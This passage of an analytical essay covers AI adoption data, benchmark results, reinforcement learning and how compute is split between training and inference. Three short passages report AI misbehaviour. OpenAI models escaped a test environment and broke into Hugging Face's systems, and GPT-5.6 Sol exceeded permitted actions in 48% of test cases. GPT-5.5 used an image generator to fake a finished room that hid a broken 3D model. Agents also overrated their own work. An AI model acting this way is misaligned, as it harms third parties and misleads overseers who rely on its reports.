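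| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (saved instructions for a task) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

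Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on context, including access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output. They argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. The argument is weaker for personal accounts, since someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has no obvious reason to open an agent built for software development.

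Lawyers make a fairer comparison. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average legal user at organisations outside OpenAI produced 1.9% of their tokens with Codex, while the average lawyer at OpenAI produced more than 85%. OpenAI's lawyers have no limit on how much they use AI, get plenty of help from colleagues, and work for a company that wants Codex to succeed. Some of their use may be enthusiasm or politeness towards their employer. Still, the model's limits alone can't easily explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points within one profession.

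In January 2026 OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions on Codex during this period, so the rise could be an example of better use. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, and the Codex software was improving, so the usage data don't show how much each contributed.

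People outside OpenAI have also given Codex larger jobs. The share of sampled personal users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A language model estimated these durations from the requests, and OpenAI advises treating them as directional. The estimates also don't show whether Codex produced usable work.

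OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January, although all had access to the same models. The leading firms were also more likely to connect AI to their data and tools. In a typical week, 21% of their users worked with plugins, which can link an agent to company systems, compared with 9% at typical firms.

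Token counts can be misleading here too. A firm that moves a job from a chatbot to an agent will produce far more tokens, whether or not the result is better, because the agent works through many steps. The same model can also need twice as many tokens per solved programming task in one agent scaffold as in another, so an inefficient set-up can move a firm into the top tenth. OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be very valuable and a long one nearly worthless.

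### New models and the demand for them

People may also use AI more because the models have improved. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined how business customers used the company's large reasoning models around the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

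The large models' share of requests rose 2.5-fold (3.5 divided by 1.4). Suppose, using an invented starting share, that they received 20 of every 100 requests in April. By November the same users would be sending 140 requests, with 70 going to the large models and 70 to smaller ones, which had received 80 before. Most of the growth in large-model use therefore came from people moving work to stronger models, and a smaller part from people making more requests. This is consistent with customers valuing better models, though changes in menus, usage limits or default settings could have caused some of the shift.

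Mokski and Sarkar also asked whether use grew fastest where the models had improved most. They measured improvement with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. Across 19 kinds of department, such as engineering or sales, GPT-5.6's gain on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.34 with the growth in the large models' share of requests.

Squaring the correlation of 0.34 shows that a straight-line relationship with benchmark gains accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. Everything else, including habits, data access and chance, accounts for the rest. A department with a benchmark gain one standard deviation above average would be expected to show growth only about a third of a standard deviation above average.

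Even this weak relationship is uncertain. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship or quite a strong one. Newsroom America also reports the study's caution that usage depends partly on things that benchmarks don't capture.

The correlation concerns only differences between departments, so the 12% is not the share of growth that new models caused. If GPT-5.6 had doubled every department's use of large models, it would have caused all of the growth without causing any of the variation, and the correlation would not reveal its effect. The 3.5-fold rise is better evidence that new models attract use, but it has no comparison group. A stronger test would give the new model to randomly chosen customers a few months before the others and compare the two groups' total use of AI.

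### Adoption and profit outside OpenAI's data

Independent surveys find that AI use is spreading steadily but that few firms can yet point to a large financial result. Their estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18%, mostly because the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function.

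AI use has risen gradually since then. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a Census figure of 19.8% for early May. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which uses the Bureau's data, reports that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees said they used AI by October, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was 21% to 24%. The Bureau counts a firm as a user whether one person asked one question or the whole staff worked with agents.

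Evidence on results is less encouraging. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI in some form, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

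These answers can be consistent with the 40 to 60 minutes a day that workers report saving. If one employee in six (a hypothetical share) used AI daily and saved 50 minutes of an eight-hour day, and nobody else saved any time, the total saving would be 1.7% of all working hours. Few executives could distinguish a change of that size from ordinary variation in sales over three years, and sales won't rise at all if people spend the saved time on something that customers don't pay for.

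The consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap between workers and firms in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Eight in ten said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, however, the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

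That flat 37% gives little support to anyone who expects quick profits from either route. Models improved greatly during the year and large firms used agents more, yet hardly any additional organisations reported a financial gain. Gains may have grown among the 37%, but this figure doesn't measure their size. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan thinks the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. McKinsey sells advice on organisational change, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, much as OpenAI does in blaming underuse.

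### From saved time to finished work

Experiments can test Balakrishnan's explanation more directly than surveys can. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues describe a field experiment that gave workers an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, the workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. The tool worked and people used it, so the first four steps had largely succeeded, but access alone didn't lead to much reorganisation.

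Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found something similar in programming, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Large gains on individual tasks turned only partly into finished software, because people still had to do the work that comes after the code is written. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a feature, and an agent makes it four times as fast. The total time falls to 77.5% of what it was (70% plus 7.5%). If the agent wrote the code instantly, the total would still be 70%. A better coding model or more use of the current one could reduce it further only by also speeding up testing, review and approval.

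Electric power is the standard historical example. The economist Paul David described in 1990 how early factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. The bigger gains came decades later, when firms put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory floor around the work. Johnston and colleagues think AI could spread faster, since a firm can try a new way of working without rebuilding a plant. That seems right for a small team, but a bank that wants to change who may approve a loan has to deal with regulators and auditors, and cheaper software won't speed them up much.

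### Unused ability or unreliable models?

Slow adoption could mean that people overlook what models can do, or that they have noticed how often the models fail. The cost of checking connects the two explanations. Suppose a person needs T minutes for a job, the model gets it right with probability p, and checking its answer takes c minutes. If the person redoes the job whenever the answer is wrong, the expected time with AI is

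c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if c < pT. GPT-5.2 completed about 70% of GDPval's tasks to the standard of industry experts. For a one-hour job at that rate, using the model pays only if checking takes less than 42 minutes. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit rises to 57 minutes.

A programmer with a good set of tests may need two minutes to check an answer, so even a fairly unreliable model saves time. A lawyer who has to reread a whole contract may need 50 minutes, and would be right to reject the 70% model and adopt the 95% one. Someone looking only at usage data would think the lawyer was failing to use an available ability. Real jobs are also often harder than GDPval's tasks, because the benchmark supplies everything needed for the task and an office usually doesn't.

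OpenAI's account of who adopts agents fits this reasoning. OpenAI writes that software came first because code gives an agent clear context and tests make the results easier to verify, while other office work often lacks both. It says agents can now do more of that work because of further scaling, advances in reinforcement learning and work on benchmarks such as GDPval. As a result, it says, agents have "increasingly found product-market fit" with office workers since the start of 2026. This partly supports the objection that Benedict Evans made in February. If office workers began using agents because the models had become good enough, some of the earlier gap was a sensible response to weaker models.

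Both explanations are probably true, for different kinds of work. When work is easy to check, as in much programming and data analysis, the large differences between people in the same job mostly reflect unused ability, and training or better connections to data should close much of the gap. Limited reliability probably explains more of the differences in work that is hard to check. A third cause of the missing profits is that even reliable help with one step does little for a firm that doesn't change the other steps.

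Usage counts can't settle how much each explanation matters, because both predict low use. An experiment could do better by randomly assigning similar teams to four groups. The first would keep an older model and its usual way of working. The second would get a newer model, the third would get training and data connections for the older one, and the fourth would get the newer model with training and data connections. After six months, the researchers would compare the finished work, including errors that customers found, and subtract the cost of the help.

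| Evidence | If people leave ability unused | If models are too unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data connections, with the older model | Finished work rises and stays higher | People try more tasks, then go back to old habits |
| The newer model, with no other help | Little change | Finished work rises |
| Experts' review of AI answers that workers threw away | Many were good enough to use | Most contained serious errors |

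Any firm that keeps records of its staff's AI use could start the last comparison without a new model. OpenAI could also check how many people who tried data analysis once were still using it three months later.

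## What new training runs add

Better use can only draw out what a model has already learned, while a new training run can add knowledge and skills or make the model less likely to make a mistake at each step of a task. Scores often rise a lot when testers try a new model on the same tasks, although the testers have usually improved the software and raised the budget too.

Tools can supply some knowledge a model lacks, such as the text of a law that changed after its training. But the model has to know enough to look for it, whereas it can use what it learned in training without a search.

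Skills a model lacks are harder to add with software around it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did better than other frontier models on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. The models all used the same scaffold, so better software can't explain the difference. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also improved at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

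Training can also change what a model does when it gets stuck. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model would go beyond what it was allowed to do when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A scaffold can also block forbidden actions, but its designers have to foresee them.

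### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole job right is qⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% reliability per step, that is about 37%.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
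| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point, so a benchmark of short questions can hide an improvement that matters a great deal for agents.

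OpenAI's results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary computer software, show a smaller step of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes. If errors were independent and any error ruined a task, Astra would make about 24% fewer errors per step than Sol, regardless of how many steps the tasks had. Since Astra was also faster, the gain doesn't seem to come from working longer on each task.

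Good checking can reduce errors without new training. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, the same as for a model that is 99.9% reliable with no checker. A programmer with thorough tests may be able to catch that many mistakes. It is much harder when the mistake is a bad assumption in a business plan, which nobody may notice until the plan fails.

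The formula also assumes that all steps are about equally hard. A model that can't read floor plans will fail a short job that depends on one but may do well on a much longer job that doesn't. For work like this, a new skill can matter more than greater reliability. Suppose a model has the skills for 20% of projects, and each project takes 100 steps at 99.9% reliability per step. It will complete about 18% of projects. Raising its reliability to 99.99% would increase this only to about 20%, while giving it the skills for another 20% of projects would double it to about 36%.

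### Paid work with better models and bigger budgets

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent attempts each one from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

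When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, has since tested newer models with a better set-up. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes these tests. The figures for November 2026 come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Score | Set-up |
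|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | Original test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Codex with a critic, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Claude Code with a critic, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code with a critic, $150 per project |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | Anthropic's November table |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic's November table, high effort |

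The testers gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 a generous set-up. The agents could operate more than 30 professional programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a high effort setting. After each draft, a separate critic agent opened the files, checked them against the client's instructions and asked for changes. The testers found this especially useful because the working agents tended to overrate their own results.

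Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore come from better use. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Even if better software and bigger budgets explained the entire rise from six projects to 20, the rise from 20 to 38 would still be more than half of the total gain.

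Fable 5 had three times Opus 4.8's budget, but this may have helped it less than it seems, because each of its tokens costs more and the testers chose both limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5 completed more work, but not necessarily at a lower price per completed project. If every project had reached its limit, each success would have cost $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5. The professionals' work was worth an average of a little under $600.

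The scores don't fit the simple explanation that errors add up over a long job. Agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken the professionals longer. They failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Hours of human work are an imperfect measure of how many steps a model needs, but the pattern suggests that missing skills caused many of the failures. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good picture of the finished room, so more attempts might have improved the picture without fixing the 3D model.

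The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match people's average score of 3.3% for four earlier models. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the newer models' success rates. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the human scores. By its scores, the new models had raised the success rate more than fivefold, when human judges found that it had roughly doubled.

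The November results call for more caution because they come from Anthropic's own table. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, or about 99, almost twice as many as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks this establishes that the model can do work that was previously impossible, but that it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He also notes that scores on some other benchmarks barely improved.

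Part of Fable 5.2's lead may come from more inference compute. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that on another set of tests, Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. If scores rose with compute as OpenAI reported for o1 in competition mathematics, four times the compute would add about 18 points, almost the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index probably rise more slowly with compute, since many of its projects depend on visual work, where longer reasoning has helped much less.

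Anthropic's advice to developers also suggests that raising a model's effort setting can only partly substitute for using a stronger model. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as saying that anyone considering the maximum effort setting should usually move to a bigger model instead. An earlier release, Fable 5, supports this. Anthropic says that even at medium effort it had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, which tests whether code meets the standards of high-quality software projects.

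High scores on shared tests don't guarantee that a model is ready for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. New models also improve unevenly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, but scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

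### The model or the software around it?

Forecasting contests offer another way to separate the effect of better models from the effect of better use, because many people build different software around the same few models. *FutureEval*, from Metaculus, a company that runs such contests, describes a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt and tournaments where developers enter bots with their own software. Differences on the leaderboard come mainly from the models, while the tournaments show what developers can add.

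Metaculus also enters its own simple bots. Each does one internet search, makes five forecasts with a plain prompt and submits a combination of them. Over four successive quarterly tournaments, the bots with the newest models always finished in the top six, and one came second. Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the software around it. The result shows that elaborate software often added little. It is weaker evidence for the value of the newest models, because many rivals could use them too.

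By autumn 2025 Metaculus had instead concluded that the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a frontier model. In its analysis of 48 bots from spring 2026, using a GPT-5 model had a correlation of only 0.26 with doing well, and using one of Anthropic's Opus models had almost no correlation. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance between bots. With so few bots, the data are also consistent with no relationship.

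These findings don't really conflict. If nearly all the bots use strong models, the choice of model can't explain much of the difference between them, even if every bot would do far worse with a model from two years earlier. Metaculus warned that some of the spring results might be noise and expects model choice to matter again. It advised developers to work on web research more than on reasoning, which makes sense because a forecast often depends on news that appeared after the model's training.

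By October 2025, language models were forecasting better than the average member of the public on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leaderboard uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The comparison doesn't show how much of the models' progress came from better software.

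Rankings of individual bots don't show how much new models add either. One of Metaculus's own bots, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 37th of the 51 most active entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In the autumn it used the same model and came 23rd of 42. A bot with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. The larger change in relative position was between the two contests with the same model. A better test would compare the accuracy of old and new models' forecasts on the same new questions, running each model with both the simple software and the best available.

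Few trials compare an older model in the best scaffold with a newer model in a plain one, and the closest examples had opposite results. In coding, GPT-4o in its best scaffold scored well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a weaker one. In medicine, o3 with Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors beat GPT-5 without the panel. A scaffold seems able to make up for an older model only when the newer model is not much better at the task.

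### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Ord credited most of the early gains from reasoning models to their longer answers, but this leaves open what reinforcement learning taught them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that it taught them little new. They studied models trained on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and compared them with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts.

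An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 0.5%. Training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 1,000 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues also found that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Six popular training methods gave similar results, and all fell well short of what the base models could do with enough attempts. However, a model could pick up new ways of reasoning through distillation, which means learning from the outputs of a stronger model.

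If this is right, reinforcement learning has much the same effect as elicitation, even though it changes the weights. It makes rare correct answers common, so users no longer need hundreds of attempts and a verifier to find them. That is very useful, but pre-training would limit how much reinforcement learning could improve a model. This would fit Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly make use of what pre-training supplies.

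Counting a problem as solved if any attempt gets the right answer can make a base model look better than it is. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, where a program has to pass several tests.

How often the model produced the right answer also matters. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it could in principle produce a proof that nobody could get from it in practice. People can use an ability that produces a solution once in 50 attempts, but not if it takes a billion.

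The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which the model works up to hard problems through easier ones, can take it beyond what its base model can do. Suppose a problem has five parts, and the base model gets each part right 5% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 3.2 million attempts, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to learn from. If the model first practised the parts separately until it got each right 90% of the time, it would solve the whole problem on 59% of attempts.

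In practice, training gave the model in that example a new ability, because no user would make 3.2 million attempts with the base model. One could still say that training added nothing new, since the base model was already capable of every step. Much of the dispute depends on whether one counts single steps or finished jobs, and finished jobs matter more for agents that do long jobs.

On short problems, the evidence still favours Yue and colleagues, and the later small-model experiments with repeated attempts also support their view. But new training methods have got past some earlier plateaus, so the limit may come more from the methods of 2025 than from reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison at that scale.

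### A new run does not have to be a larger one

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller improvements than expected from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that to OpenAI "this is a big disaster".

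OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to the new training methods behind reasoning models. Before those methods appeared in September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

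In Epoch AI's example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving on pre-training a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and experiments cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially in coding, so it probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

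As with GPT-5, progress for a time came much more from new training runs than from making the runs larger. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Over the same period, the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or by a factor of 56 in total. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller competitors.

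These figures cover only the final run that produced each model, so they understate the cost of new training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether a smaller model's cost should include part of the cost of training a large model that wrote its training data. Including it would reduce the savings from using the smaller model.

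Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this period would soon end. According to one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good data or training tasks might prevent this.

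The prediction appears to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Astra's processors were Nvidia's newer Blackwell type. If each did twice the work of an H100, Astra's run would have passed the high estimate of GPT-4.5's total computation after about 83 days.

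The 2024 reports were therefore right that pre-training was in trouble at the time, but anyone who took them to mean that training had run out of gains was wrong. Reasoning models brought large improvements first. Pre-training progress then sped up again from GPT-5.3, if OpenAI's own measurements are sound, and OpenAI returned to very large runs with Astra. It is unclear how much of Astra's gains came from size alone, because OpenAI also changed its pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment methods.

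Anthropic's November release suggests that new training can still bring large gains without a much larger model. Fable 5.2 costs less per token than Fable 5.1 and produces output up to 30% faster, so it is probably not much bigger. Yet METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on a test of how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model, along with information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

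## Dividing computing power between training and use

Training a new model and running an existing one use much the same chips, so a developer that does more of one has less capacity for the other. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the resulting model, but someone has to pay for extra inference every time the model answers.

### How many uses pay for a training run

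Take an improvement that a developer could get either way. Extra training would cost F dollars once. Extra inference would cost v dollars on every task, or vN dollars over N tasks. The two bills are equal when vN = F, so the break-even number of tasks is

N = F / v = (extra training cost) / (extra inference cost per use)

If a training run costs $500 million and extra inference costs $0.50 a task, the two cost the same at one billion tasks. The extra inference would cost $50 million for 100 million tasks, a tenth as much as training, and $5 billion for ten billion tasks, ten times as much.

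A popular product can plausibly reach a billion tasks. OpenAI has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so one such task from each would be enough. Specialist work usually involves far fewer tasks. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems before the October release. Spread over those problems, $500 million comes to $125,000 each, while the successful attempts cost perhaps $100 to $1,000 each. If extra inference can solve a few thousand hard problems at all, it is almost certainly the cheaper way to solve them.

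The break-even point depends heavily on which costs and tasks one counts. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a $500 million run also needs $4.5 billion of experiments, break-even rises to ten billion tasks, though the experiments may also help later models. N should include only tasks where the improvement matters. If one request in fifty is hard enough to benefit, reaching a billion such tasks takes 50 billion requests. The model also has to earn back its cost before a successor replaces it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025, and completing a billion tasks in four months would require about 8 million a day.

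A developer may also divide computing power differently from someone who had to pay for both training and inference, because the developer pays for training but customers often pay for inference by the token. Usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. A longer answer earns Anthropic more money from customers who pay by usage, but only adds to its costs when the customer has a flat subscription.

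### How far each can replace the other

The formula assumes that either training or inference can produce the same gain. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far this is true. They looked at five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning, pruning (removing the weights that matter least) and overtraining (training a smaller model on more data than usual so that it costs less to run).

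The last column of the table below, which follows from their ranges, gives the ratio of total inference compute to training compute at which making the whole trade would save compute.

| Trade, at equal performance | Training compute | Inference compute per use | Inference bill before the trade, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more | Below 10% to below 1% |
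| Tasks that need a chain of reasoning | 100 times less | 100 to 1,000 times more | Below 1% to below 0.1% |
| Tasks with cheap, automatic checking | 1,000 to 10,000 times less | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more | Below about 0.001% to 0.0001% |
| The reverse trade, for most tasks | 10 to 100 times more | 10 times less | Above 10 times to above 110 times |

Training a model with less computing power and using far more on each answer reduces the total only when people use the model very little. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to offer models with low running costs to the public, and to keep more capable versions that cost more to run for themselves or a few customers.

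Villalobos and Atkinson thought a good combination of techniques, usually no more than two, could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their estimates for language tasks excluded those that depend on specific facts or very particular skills. The estimates also date from July 2023, before reasoning models, which already use much more computing power on each answer than GPT-4 did, so some of the potential gains they identified have already been made.

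### Why spending might balance

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference. For example, a developer that spends 100 times as much on inference as on training should be able to save money by training more.

In one example, a developer starts with one unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets the developer cut inference tenfold at the same quality, total compute falls from 101 units to 20, with ten for each. Shifting further toward training would eventually raise the total again, since 100 units of training and one of inference also add up to 101.

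The exchange rate need not be one to one. Let β be the number of tenfold increases in training that replace α tenfold cuts in inference. Starting from training compute T and total inference compute I, every combination of the form

10^(−βt) T and 10^(αt) I

gives the same performance, whatever the value of t. If T and I are already the cheapest combination, a small change in t can't lower the total, so its derivative at t = 0 must be zero. This gives αI = βT, and training's share of the total is

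T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

If a tenfold increase in training computing power makes up for a hundredfold cut in inference, for instance, training should get two thirds of the total. A developer who split 300 units evenly could raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37%, and get the same performance with about 283 units.

The balance between training and inference is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. Villalobos and Atkinson's ranges put training's share between one third and two thirds. The figures Ord used, in which 1,000 times as much inference matches 100 times as much pre-training, give pre-training 60%. His estimate for reinforcement learning, in which 10,000 times as much training matches 100 times as much inference, gives training one third. Spending on one would be ten times spending on the other only if the exchange rate, measured in orders of magnitude, were ten to one.

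When a developer divides its spending between training and inference in the cheapest way, an extra dollar spent on either one brings the same improvement. Spending that dollar on inference is better than spending it on training only if the developer has been spending too little on inference.

Wider adoption even strengthens the case for training. The 100 units of inference in Epoch AI's example could come from a hundredfold rise in the number of users. At a one-to-one exchange rate, the developer would then use the least computing power in total by training ten times as much and using a tenth as much on each answer. At this rate, the best amount of training grows with the square root of the number of uses.

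The argument assumes that training and inference can replace each other near the developer's current position. Epoch AI thinks the most likely way for this to fail is that the known techniques run out. A developer might have made its models as cheap to run as it can and still use most of its compute for inference. The analysis also leaves out limits on chip memory, which may affect inference more than training, and the falling price of compute, which favours spending later. Finally, it assumes that developers can foresee demand. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, priced well above its long-term contracts.

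### Where the computing power goes

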